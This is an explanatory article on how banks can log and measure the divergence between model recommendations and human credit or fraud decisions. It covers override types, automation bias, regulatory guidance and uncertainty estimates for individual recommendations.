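# Measuring the divergence between AI recommendations and human decisions in banks

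## How banks combine AI recommendations with human decisions

Banks use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, how high a credit limit should be and which payments look like fraud. Some of these decisions are made without human review. For others, the model makes a recommendation and an employee makes the final decision. Any difference between the two is a divergence. The divergence rate, which is simple to compute but easy to misread, is the share of human-reviewed cases in which the final decision differs from the recommendation.

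The models banks use have changed a good deal. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It describes banks that approve or decline credit card and car loan requests with neural networks or with gradient boosting machines, which add up the results of many small decision trees. It also describes banks as more cautious about using AI in core front-office decisions, which probably helps explain why a person so often makes the final decision.

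### The path of one loan application

When someone applies for a personal loan, the bank gathers data from the application, the credit file and its own records, and a model uses the data to estimate risk. The traditional model is a scorecard, which assigns points to each answer on the application or credit file and adds them up to a score. According to a March 2007 chapter of the credit card lending examination manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank supervisor, the modeler builds a scorecard from a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and looks for the characteristics that separate good from bad. In lending to borrowers with sound credit histories, "bad" tends to mean a payment 90 days late, a record of late payment or a debt the bank has written off.

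A credit score only ranks applicants by risk. To estimate that an applicant has, say, a 9% chance of default, the bank has to compare past scores with the default rates that followed and adjust for the kind of applicant it sees now. Matching predicted probabilities to observed default rates in this way is called calibration. The FDIC points out that the same credit bureau score carries different odds of default at different banks. A model can therefore rank every applicant correctly and still put many of them on the wrong side of the approval cutoff.

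Management sets this line, called the cutoff, by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the extra losses. If this bank declines anyone above 8%, the recommendation for the woman at 9% is to decline. Raising the cutoff to 10% would change the recommendation to approve, even though nothing about her or the model had changed. Some banks also set a band around the cutoff and send every application inside it to a person. Her application falls in such a band, so it goes to an underwriter, the employee who judges credit applications.

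Suppose a model recommends declining a loan applicant, but the underwriter notices that the income figure comes from months of parental leave and that the applicant has since returned to full pay. The underwriter approves the loan, and over the next few years the bank finds out whether she repays it, which it could not have done if the underwriter had followed the recommendation. Statisticians call this lack of outcomes for declined applicants the problem of selective labels. Lenders have long worked around it with reject inference, in which the modeler makes assumptions about how rejected applicants would have performed. The FDIC explains that lenders rely on assumptions because lending to people they would otherwise reject, just to improve a model, would cost too much.

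To measure divergence afterwards, the bank has to keep a record at every step.

| Step | What to log | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The inputs as they stood when the model ran | Separating bad data from a bad model |
| Estimate | The unrounded default probability and the model version | Seeing how close the case was to the cutoff |
| Cutoff | The cutoff and policy rules in force that day | Reconstructing the recommendation later |
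| Recommendation | Approve or decline, with amount, rate and limit, in a field nobody can overwrite | Any comparison at all |
| Review | Why the case went to a person, who reviewed it, when they saw the recommendation, how long they spent, what new information they found | Telling a considered agreement from a quick one |
| Final decision | The decision and its terms, the time, and the reason for any change | Sorting divergences by type and cause |
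| Outcome | The repayment record, or a note that no outcome can exist | Checking who was right, where anyone can |

If a bank's system has a single "decision" field, divergence can't be measured because the underwriter's entry replaces the model's and every archived case looks like agreement. Which applications people review matters almost as much. A bank that sends only borderline applications to people will probably show a higher rate of divergence than a bank that sends all of them, even with the same model and equally careful staff, because the easy cases are not counted.

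Newer tools make the AI's recommendation harder to identify. The FSB draft describes a medium-sized regional bank that built an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. The software extracts figures from financial documents and drafts the credit narrative, which cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It extracted figures with over 80% accuracy, and credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. An approver who starts from such a draft may never see a plain "approve" or "decline". To measure divergence, the bank then has to save the original draft and compare it with the version the approver signed. It also has to check the extracted figures, because accepting a wrong figure is as much a deferral to the AI as accepting a wrong recommendation.

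### Overrides, changed terms and alerts

An override is a divergence in which a person replaces the recommended outcome. Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, classifies overrides by direction. In a low-side override, the bank accepts a risk the system would reject, as the underwriter did with the woman returning from leave. In a high-side override, the bank rejects a risk the system would accept. For example, the model might put another applicant's chance of default at 3% and recommend approval, but the underwriter calls the employer named on the form, finds that no such company exists, and declines the application.

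The terms "low-side override" and "high-side override" fit scores on which higher means safer. On such a scale, a low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override declines one who scored above it. With default probabilities, higher means riskier, so a low-side override approves an applicant whose number is above the cutoff. A bank that mixes the two scales in one report can easily confuse the two kinds of override. The bank can see whether a borrower approved through a low-side override repays, but it usually never finds out whether a high-side override was justified, because the applicant was declined.

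Definitions of "override" vary. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), by the compliance consultancy Asurity, also counts a changed interest rate or fee as an override, and treats overrides as one type of exception, meaning any departure from the bank's lending policy. A narrower definition limits "override" to a reversed outcome and uses "divergence" for other differences, which can be large. If the model recommends a credit card with an $8,000 limit and the underwriter grants one with $5,000, a yes-or-no comparison records agreement even though the limit is $3,000, or 37.5%, lower than recommended. For terms like these, a bank needs to record the size and direction of each change as well as the number of changes. Size also matters for fair lending because, according to Asurity, one demographic group may receive exceptions as often as another but receive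 smaller ones. Asurity also advises lenders to test high-side and low-side overrides separately.

The same comparison applies, with little change, to fraud and money-laundering work. A monitoring model flags a payment and recommends closing or escalating the alert, an analyst decides, and the log records both the recommendation and the decision. Closing an alert that the model recommended escalating corresponds to a low-side override, because the analyst accepts a risk that the model's recommendation would have avoided. Escalating an alert that the model recommended closing corresponds to a high-side override. Banks learn the outcomes differently, however. Customers tend to report stolen money, so a bank often finds out that it wrongly closed a fraud alert, but it may never find out that it wrongly closed a money-laundering alert because nobody reports the mistake.

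Sometimes people review the rules that produce alerts instead of the alerts. The FSB draft describes a large international bank that uses an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, to watch for new fraud patterns and propose detection rules. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year. The FSB does not report how often the analysts rejected or rewrote a proposed rule, which would be the starting point for measuring divergence.

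### Where people stand around the model

Three arrangements recur in the literature. As the FSB defines them, "human-in-the-loop" means that a person approves every decision. "Human-on-the-loop" means that people step in periodically or when needed, for instance when the model's confidence in an output is low. "Human-in-command" means that people decide how much autonomy the system has, what it may never do, and how to manage its overall impact.

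Each arrangement leaves different data. If people approve every case, the bank has a recommendation and a final decision for each one. If they step in only on exceptions, it has such pairs only for the exceptions, and for the other cases it knows only that nobody intervened. If they only set limits from above, the bank has no pairs unless it has people decide a sample of finished cases afresh. Under any of these arrangements, customers' appeals against declined loans add some late divergences, which should have their own label in the log because the customer prompted the second look.

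Sources do not always use these labels the same way. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the three forms to levels of risk and say human-on-the-loop suits financial fraud detection. But in their example of human-in-command, a researcher approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which looks much like what the FSB would call human-in-the-loop. What a bank can measure depends on who sees which cases and when, not on the label in its policy document.

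Banks may also be moving away from the arrangement in which divergence is easiest to count, where the AI recommends or prepares and a person decides. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, sets out an "AI autonomy spectrum". People move along it through five roles, according to a summary by the law firm TLT, *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The easily counted arrangement is in the middle of this range, whereas an observer watches a system that acts continuously within agreed limits and has far fewer single decisions to disagree with. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance, out in October, responds to this shift by asking firms for clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval,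 according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

A person who approves AI recommendations may accept them without enough independent checking, a tendency called automation bias. Ordinary working conditions encourage it. An underwriter may have forty files to clear and know from experience that the model is usually right. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes a written reason and perhaps a conversation with a manager. The FSB lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among the misconceptions that weaken oversight, and says that reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives of the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability matters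 more than having a human in the loop.

### What agreement and disagreement can mean

The central difficulty in using divergence to judge oversight is that a low rate can mean either that the model is good or that review has become a formality. Suppose two banks each review 1,000 applications and depart from the recommendation in ten, so both report a divergence rate of 1%. At the first, underwriters read every file, found the model right 990 times and corrected it the other ten. At the second, underwriters accepted every recommendation without reading the files, and the ten changes came after customers complained to a branch manager. The divergence rate does not measure whether each bank's underwriters would have caught more errors if the model had made more.

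A high override rate is also hard to interpret. If underwriters reverse 300 recommendations in 1,000, the model may be out of date, or the underwriters may know things about local employers that aren't in the data. They may also be inconsistent or favour some applicants over others, or management may want to increase lending. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* quotes a speaker who says that frequent overriding risks uneven treatment of applicants, but that a bank may do it to expand a particular type of lending, so long as it overrides "on a fair and equal basis".

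Banks have long tracked overrides in credit scoring. The bulletin behind that article dates from May 1997. In it, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, told them to review tracking reports on their scoring models, "including the performance of overrides", and named excessive overrides among the problems its examiners had found. The OCC warned in its news release that these could undermine a scoring model's integrity. The FSB's draft suggests that firms using AI agents investigate not only overrides that point to pervasive misalignment but also people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which it calls rubber-stamping.

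The newer step is to compare each human decision with an estimate of how uncertain the recommendation was. Recommendation uncertainty is how likely the recommendation would be to change if the bank could correct the model's estimate of default risk, and it differs from the risk itself. If the cutoff is 8%, the recommendation to decline an applicant with a 30% chance of default is fairly safe, because the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change it. The recommendation to approve an applicant at 7.9% is much less certain, even though that applicant is much less likely to default.

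That makes agreement somewhat more informative. Underwriters can be expected to accept nearly every clear-cut recommendation. If they also accept nearly every recommendation that a small correction would reverse, the bank has reason to examine how they work, but not yet proof that they have stopped checking. The FSB's draft includes both tracked overrides and confidence scores but does not combine them into one measure. A bank can choose to monitor them together, but no established rule requires it.

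## What regulators ask for and what banks report

US bank supervisors have written about overrides since at least 1997. For most of that time they worried that bankers overruled the model too often. The opposite worry, that reviewers approve whatever the model recommends, appears mostly in newer documents about AI. Few of these documents are binding. The legal duties mainly concern ratings that banks use to calculate capital, discrimination in lending and, in the EU, automated decisions about individuals. None of them specifies what share of recommendations a bank's staff should reject.

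### Overrides in US credit scoring

The OCC's bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) contained the most detailed US instructions. The OCC wrote that an excessive level of overrides "negates the use of scoring models". Each approval below the cutoff adds risk that the lender did not plan for.

The OCC sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule that management has made for certain kinds of application. An informational override relies on information that isn't in the model, such as large deposits the applicant keeps at the bank. An intuitive override rests on a "gut feeling". The OCC told managers to count each kind and measure how the loans performed. The sorting also helps in judging oversight, because a policy override applies a decision head office made in advance, so it isn't evidence that an underwriter thought about the file.

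The OCC also defined two override rates. The high-side rate is the share of applicants scoring above the cutoff whom the bank declines. The low-side rate is the share of applicants scoring below the cutoff whom the bank approves. Suppose 800 applicants score above the cutoff and 200 below. If the bank declines 40 of the 800, its high-side rate is 5%. If it approves 30 of the 200, its low-side rate is 15%.

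These denominators include applicants whose files nobody reviewed. If the bank approved 600 of the 800 automatically, its underwriters made all 40 declines among the 200 high-scoring files they saw, a disagreement rate of 20%. Two banks that did the same work could therefore report 5% and 20%, depending on which denominator they used.

Some banks that use a cutoff band reported fewer overrides by leaving out all applicants who scored within the band. In the OCC's example, applicants who score between 190 and 210 go to an analyst. The OCC called leaving them out inappropriate and recommended treating 210 as the cutoff, so that approving someone at 200 counts as a low-side override. The OCC was in effect already telling banks to count the most uncertain recommendations, although it was concerned about the credit quality of marginal borrowers, not whether analysts were reading the files.

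The bulletin sets no threshold for excessive overrides. The OCC thought the threshold should depend on the product, whether the model advised an underwriter or ran an automated system, and how recently the bank had introduced it. It left banks to set their own maximum rates and wanted them to phase out overrides "not demonstrated to be effective". That is a reasonable test for low-side overrides, but high-side overrides can hardly pass it because a declined loan has no repayment record.

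Ten years later, the FDIC's 2007 credit card examination chapter, *Scoring and Modeling*, told examiners that a high volume of overrides "is equivalent to having no cut-off score". It added that overrides can seriously compromise later validation of the model. For example, if underwriters reject the worst applicants the model accepts, the remaining loans perform well and the model looks better than it is.

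The same chapter has an early supervisory mention of confidence scores, in a passage about software that estimates property values. Vendors often supply a score for how accurate each valuation is. The FDIC told examiners to check that managers understood these scores and had chosen score levels suited to the risk of each transaction, but it did not connect the scores to overrides.

Both agencies' passages on overrides covered people who disagreed with the model too much, but not people who never disagreed. The OCC came closest to addressing a lack of disagreement when it told banks that combine a model with human judgement to confirm regularly that both were valid.

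### Overrides and discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. The OCC explained in 1997 that if a bank decides by score alone, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so treating them differently does not legally count as disparate treatment. But if underwriters can override the score, the bank has to be able to explain why they did so for one applicant and not for another.

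The OCC described two comparisons its examiners might make. They could start with white applicants (or another comparison group) whom the bank approved through an override and look for minority applicants with similar scores whom it declined. Or they could start with minority applicants whom the bank declined through an override and look for white applicants with similar scores whom it approved. Either way, they would then ask whether the declined applicants were as well qualified as the approved ones.

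Suppose the cutoff is 200 and two applicants with similar finances both score 195. The underwriter approves the white applicant and declines the Black applicant. Only the approval is an override, because the decline follows the model's recommendation. A bank that keeps detailed notes only on overrides therefore has no explanation on file for the decline, the decision most likely to be unlawful. For fair-lending purposes, a bank needs records of decisions that follow the model as much as it needs records of overrides.

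The OCC advised banks to avoid illegal treatment by writing down who may override a score and when, and by giving all applicants similar help with their applications. It has since withdrawn the bulletin, but the Act still applies. Researchers have measured disparities in overrides using lending records.

### The duty to track overrides of ratings

Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against possible loan losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, set conditions for this in the mid-2000s, and national supervisors wrote them into their rulebooks. For example, Saudi Arabia's central bank, SAMA, told banks in *Overrides* (2006) to identify overrides and "separately track their performance". SAMA now lists that text as no longer applicable. Bahrain's central bank, the CBB, used nearly the same words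 in a rule dated April 2008.

These rules cover the rating, not the decision to lend. If a model puts a company in risk grade 6 and a credit officer moves it to grade 5, the bank may well lend to the company at either grade and change only the amount of capital it holds against the loan. A bank can therefore have many rating overrides but few divergences in its lending decisions, so it can't use the override figures in its capital reports as evidence about loan review.

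The CBB also requires banks to monitor cases in which people excluded variables or altered inputs. This monitoring can catch divergence that a comparison of final decisions with recommendations would miss. An officer who thinks the model rates a company too low can raise the revenue forecast and rerun the model until it recommends approval. The final decision then matches the recommendation, and a log that keeps only the last run records agreement.

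The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation is stricter. It requires banks that use their own ratings to analyse how loans performed after someone overrode the rating, both overall and for each person responsible. This is probably the closest binding banking law comes to measuring individual reviewers, but the analysis leaves out officers who accept every rating.

The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to document and justify overrides, have someone with the right authority approve them, and report them to senior management and the board. The teams that develop and validate a model must find out whether its weaknesses caused the overrides. The CBUAE also forbids banks to ignore the outputs of an approved model, even when they are commercially disappointing. Such controls are useful because a sales team will usually want a better rating for its client. But each control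 makes disagreeing with the model more work than agreeing with it, so a bank that adopts them should expect its override rate to fall even if its models haven't improved.

### What replaced SR 11-7

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, was the main US text on bank models for 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's letter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC wrote together. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that agency's copy of the 2011 guidance and the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

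The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides. It does cover comparing model outputs with real outcomes, and the agencies note that such comparisons help to evaluate expert judgement when a model's design relies on it. They also recommend "effective challenge", in which independent experts criticise the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. This is a different job from an underwriter's, so a bank could challenge its credit model very well even if its underwriters did not review applications.

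The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. This includes a neural network that recommends declining a loan but excludes a language model that drafts the credit proposal. For tools outside the scope, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies refer banks to the banks' own risk management. The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, such as a monitoring system that flags every cash deposit above a set amount.

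The guidance is not enforceable in itself. The OCC states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. In April the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

US supervisors withdrew their most detailed instructions on measuring override rates in April 2026. Less than two months later, the FSB, whose members include US authorities, proposed override tracking as a sound practice.

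### The Financial Stability Board's proposal

The FSB presented its 12 draft practices as options to choose from and said it did not intend to create an international standard. Under Sound Practice 10, on human oversight, a bank would track when people override AI recommendations, analyse the patterns, and use the results to improve both the AI system and the review process.

The patterns matter because the same number of overrides can result from different faults. If underwriters across a bank keep approving self-employed applicants whom the model would decline, and most of these borrowers repay, the model probably overestimates the risk of irregular income, and the bank should fix the model. If one underwriter out of twelve makes nearly all of these approvals, the bank should first talk to that underwriter.

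To prevent automation bias, the FSB also proposes that banks assess whether their reviewers are effective and reward them for the quality of their decisions, so that reviewers have a reason to be thorough. Footnote 71 gives prompting humans for feedback in particular situations and providing confidence scores for outputs as examples of helpful system design. The FSB also mentions confidence scores in its description of human-on-the-loop oversight.

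In both places, the score helps direct a person's attention before the decision. To use the scores as evidence about oversight, a bank would have to compare them with the overrides afterwards. It has to plan for that, especially if it buys its models. The FSB advises banks to check how far a vendor designed a product to allow meaningful oversight. That check should probably include whether the bank can see and store the score for each case.

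The FSB's advice to investigate both rubber-stamping and pervasive misalignment appears in its list of steps for generative AI and AI agents, but not among its steps for all AI. A bank could still take the same step for a credit scorecard. The FSB does not say how many approvals in a row should prompt an investigation, and its discussion of human oversight includes no evidence that banks make better decisions when they track overrides.

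The FSB's draft also recommends that the people who monitor a system after launch be different from those who designed it, which affects who should measure overrides. Developers may be inclined to see an override as the reviewer's mistake, while the reviewer's manager may be inclined to blame the model.

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), human oversight is still the tenth of 12 practices, all of them voluntary. The Express Tribune reported that the FSB called for more intensive oversight of agents in higher-risk uses and dropped its suggestion that firms treat them as "synthetic employees". The FSB now tells firms to recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Neither news report covers override tracking or rubber-stamping, so a bank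 should check the final text before relying on the June wording.

The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks among those who commented on the draft. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms in Europe, Asia and North America, also commented. It broadly supported the practices but asked the FSB to avoid wording that could seem to require human oversight of every use of AI. It argued that for lower-risk and internal uses, automated alerts, independent testing and comparison with other models may work as well as manual review and be easier to sustain.

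The GFMA has an interest in fewer manual reviews, but its argument is sensible for low-stakes outputs, because a person who approves thousands of them adds little except a record of approval. The argument is much weaker for declined loans, which affect customers directly, and the GFMA itself distinguishes low-risk uses from those that affect customers.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. Under the proposal, a bank would rate the risk of each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. MAS would also expect controls over the life of a system, including human oversight. A bank's reliance on a model depends partly on whether people actually review its outputs, so divergence data could help the bank support its risk rating,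 although MAS did not propose a divergence rate. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well a bank follows them can affect how MAS assesses it.

In the UK, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from supervision, contact with the industry and the regulator's AI testing programmes.

### EU law and meaningful human involvement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Systems that only assess companies fall outside this category. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. A bank that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and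 authority.

The Act requires the bank to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but not to calculate how often these people disagree with the system. The OCC estimated in 1997 that a borrower's creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. A bank that deleted its logs after six months could therefore count its overrides but could not find out which were right.

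The Act as adopted applies these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law that has applied since 2018, probably matters more for measuring divergence. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a contract makes such a decision necessary, but the person can then ask for a human to step in. Under guidelines from EU data protection authorities, banks cannot avoid this rule just by putting an employee at the end of the process. The employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

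In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for details of the data it held on her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

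That finding implies little divergence, because banks that refuse almost everyone with a low score have a low-side override rate close to zero. A lender that declines 990 of every 1,000 low-scoring applicants looks much more like the banks in the SCHUFA case than one that declines 700. The first lender's lawyers would want evidence that employees had examined the files and had their own reasons for declining, because the decisions alone suggest that the score determined the outcome.

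The figure would not settle the legal question, though. The court set no percentage, and a lender might decline 99% of low-scoring applicants because their files contain serious problems that any careful underwriter would find. A lower figure doesn't guarantee compliance either, because the right belongs to each applicant. If nobody read a woman's file, the bank's careful review of 300 others doesn't help her. To show compliance, the bank needs a record for each application of who looked at it, what they checked, and whether they could have approved it.

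The SCHUFA ruling was about a score from an outside agency. When a bank uses its own model, it both produces the score and makes the decision, so the question is whether its employee's involvement was meaningful. Here too, agreement data could be one piece of evidence among several.

### What bankers say about human review

A survey can record how worried bankers are about automation bias, but not how often it happens. If a third of the bankers in a survey called it the greatest human-centred risk of AI, some might have chosen it after watching colleagues click through files and others after reading an article about it. Their answers would look the same, so the result would not show that reviewers at a third of banks defer to their models.

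In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms how they were using AI, and 118 firms answered. They reported that 55% of the uses involved some degree of automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The firms were describing how they had designed their systems, so the figures don't measure how often anyone changed an output. A bank whose underwriters correct one recommendation in ten could have given the same answer as a bank whose underwriters correct none.

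Alexander reported in May 2026 that regulators have their own doubts about relying on human reviewers. The Bank of England's AI Consortium, where the Bank discusses AI with outside experts, has also heard doubts about whether human review can work at scale.

Suppose a bank's fraud model produces 20,000 alerts a day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 210 analysts working eight-hour days. If the bank has 50 analysts and sends them every alert, they have a little over a minute for each, and a low divergence rate may only mean that they are rushing. If they take the full five minutes, they can review only 4,800 alerts a day, and the divergence rate doesn't cover the other 15,200.

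## Estimating the uncertainty of each recommendation

A bank with too few reviewers has good reason to focus them on the recommendations most likely to be wrong. To find those, it needs to know how easily a correction to the model's estimate would reverse each recommendation. Many systems display a confidence score, but people use the term loosely. Konuk, Welch and colleagues point out in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that the probability an ordinary classifier produces is already a form of confidence. A screen that shows 92% confidence that an applicant will repay may therefore only be restating her estimated default risk of 8%, without showing the underwriter how far off that estimate might be.

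### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain recommendations

Suppose a bank declines anyone whose default risk is above 10%, and it estimates an applicant's risk at 5%. The bank has lent to thousands of similar people, so it knows this risk to within about half a percentage point. Whether the applicant will repay is still uncertain, because about five in every 100 such borrowers default and nobody can tell which five. Statisticians call this chance in the outcome aleatoric uncertainty. The recommendation to approve the applicant is still firm, because the true risk would have to be more than twice the estimate to change it.

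If he does default, the approval was still sound. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is a mistake to judge a decision by its result when chance plays a part, because someone can weigh the evidence correctly and be unlucky. A bank that counted every default as a wrong approval would count one in 20 of these sound approvals as errors.

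Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the 5% itself. It comes from limited data and from choices in building the model, and data on more past loans usually reduces it. The split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the information the model uses about each applicant. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that adding a variable can separate applicants who used to look alike, which reduces the uncertainty due to chance. But a model with more variables needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty often grows.

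Doubt about the recommendation depends on the error in the estimate and on how close the estimate is to the cutoff. Suppose two applicants both have an estimated risk of 8%, with the cutoff still at 10%. The first applicant's estimate has a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.5 percentage points, and the second's has a standard error of 3 points. The distance to the cutoff, measured in standard errors, is:

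(cutoff − estimate) ÷ standard error

For the first applicant this is (10 − 8) ÷ 0.5 = 4. For the second it is (10 − 8) ÷ 3, or about 0.67. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the first applicant's true risk has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the cutoff, and the second's has about a 25% chance. Only the second recommendation is therefore in real doubt, even though both applicants have the same estimated risk.

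The normal curve is a rough guide here because it allows risks below zero. For low risks, it is better to do the same calculation on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses, which gives about 27% for the second applicant.

Some standard measures of uncertainty ignore the cutoff. Shannon entropy, for example, measures how evenly a prediction is divided between two outcomes, so it peaks at a probability of 50%. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a hypothetical lender whose model predicts the more likely outcome. The measure fits there because the cutoff is in effect 50%. At a bank with a 10% cutoff, a flag for entropy above 0.9 (the maximum is 1) would pick out applicants with default risks between about 32% and 68%, most of whom are clear declines. It would miss everyone near the cutoff, where entropy is only 0.47.

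### Measuring the error in one estimate

A model normally gives one number per applicant, with no standard error. To get one, the bank can find out how much the number would have varied if the training data had been slightly different. The usual method is the bootstrap:

1. From its training data of, say, 50,000 past loans, the bank draws 50,000 at random, putting each loan back before drawing the next. Some loans come up several times, and about 37% never come up.
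2. It trains a new model on this sample in the same way as the original.
3. It repeats both steps until it has about 100 models.
4. It runs the applicant's data through all of them.
5. It takes the standard deviation of the 100 estimates as the standard error.

The bank can also count how many of the models put the applicant above the cutoff. Suppose there are only ten models, and they estimate her risk at 4, 5, 5, 7, 7, 8, 9, 11, 11 and 13%. The average is 8% and the standard deviation is about 3 points. Three of the ten estimates would lead to a recommendation to decline her, which gives a recommendation uncertainty of 30% without assuming a normal curve, though this figure is crude with so few models.

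Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, used this method, typically with 101 models, to study how arbitrary individual classifications are. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two randomly chosen models agree about a person. It runs from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. In an experiment with US data on reoffending, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 18% of the models disagreed with the majority about them. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models were split almost evenly. This disagreement was not visible in the average error rates, though loan data may well behave differently. The number of models on each side of the cutoff is probably easier to explain to a bank's underwriters than self-consistency.

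Researchers also use these groups of models, called ensembles, to separate chance from doubt about the estimate. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the extremes. The uncertainty is all chance if every model predicts a 50% risk, and all doubt about the estimate if half the models predict 0% and the other half 100%. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which uses ensembles of ten models, gives the usual formula. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, the chance part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the rest is doubt about the estimate.

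This formula can mislead a lender. Suppose half the models put an applicant's default risk at 4% and half at 12%. Total uncertainty is then 0.402 and the chance part is 0.386, so only about 4% of the total counts as doubt about the estimate. Yet if the bank's cutoff lies between 4% and 12%, half the models would decline her. To judge how secure a recommendation is, the bank has to compare the models' estimates with its cutoff.

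The bootstrap can also miss errors that all 100 models share because they use the same variables and design. Cooper and colleagues note that perfectly consistent models can still be wrong. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) deals with a related problem, that several models can perform almost equally well overall and still give the same person conflicting risk estimates. A bank can test for this by adding other types of models to its ensemble. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the overlap between the models' predictions is what matters, and that the problem may be much less severe than worst-case analysis suggests.

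It is not clear that elaborate methods are worth the extra effort. Konuk and colleagues compared seven types of model in a system that referred ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours to doctors when its predictions were uncertain. No certainty measure was clearly best, and the simplest approach was competitive. Ensembles had a slight advantage on scans from hospitals not in the training data. That may matter to a bank moving into a new market, although a tumour classifier is only loosely comparable to a credit model.

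### Sets of plausible outcomes

A bank that buys its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it 100 times, but split conformal prediction needs only the model's outputs and some past cases with known results. Unlike most methods, it fixes the level of confidence first and then adjusts the prediction to fit, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

Suppose the bank sets aside 999 finished loans that the model never trained on. Each loan's error score is one minus the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A loan with an estimated default risk of 8% scores 0.08 if it was repaid and 0.92 if it defaulted. For 90% coverage, the bank sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as its threshold. For a new applicant, it calculates the score for each possible outcome and keeps those that score at or below the threshold.

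The method assumes that the old loans and the new one are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have arrived in any order. If they are, the new loan's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it falls in the lowest 900 at least 90% of the time.

In lending, however, 90% coverage can be useless. If only 5% of borrowers default, a bank could give every applicant a set containing just "repays" and be right 95% of the time. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each outcome. For example, 90% of a lender's past defaulters might have had an estimated default risk of 4% or more, and 90% of its past repayers an estimated risk of 15% or less. Every applicant at 4% or above then gets "defaults" in their set, and every applicant at 15% or below gets "repays", so applicants from 4% to 15% get both.

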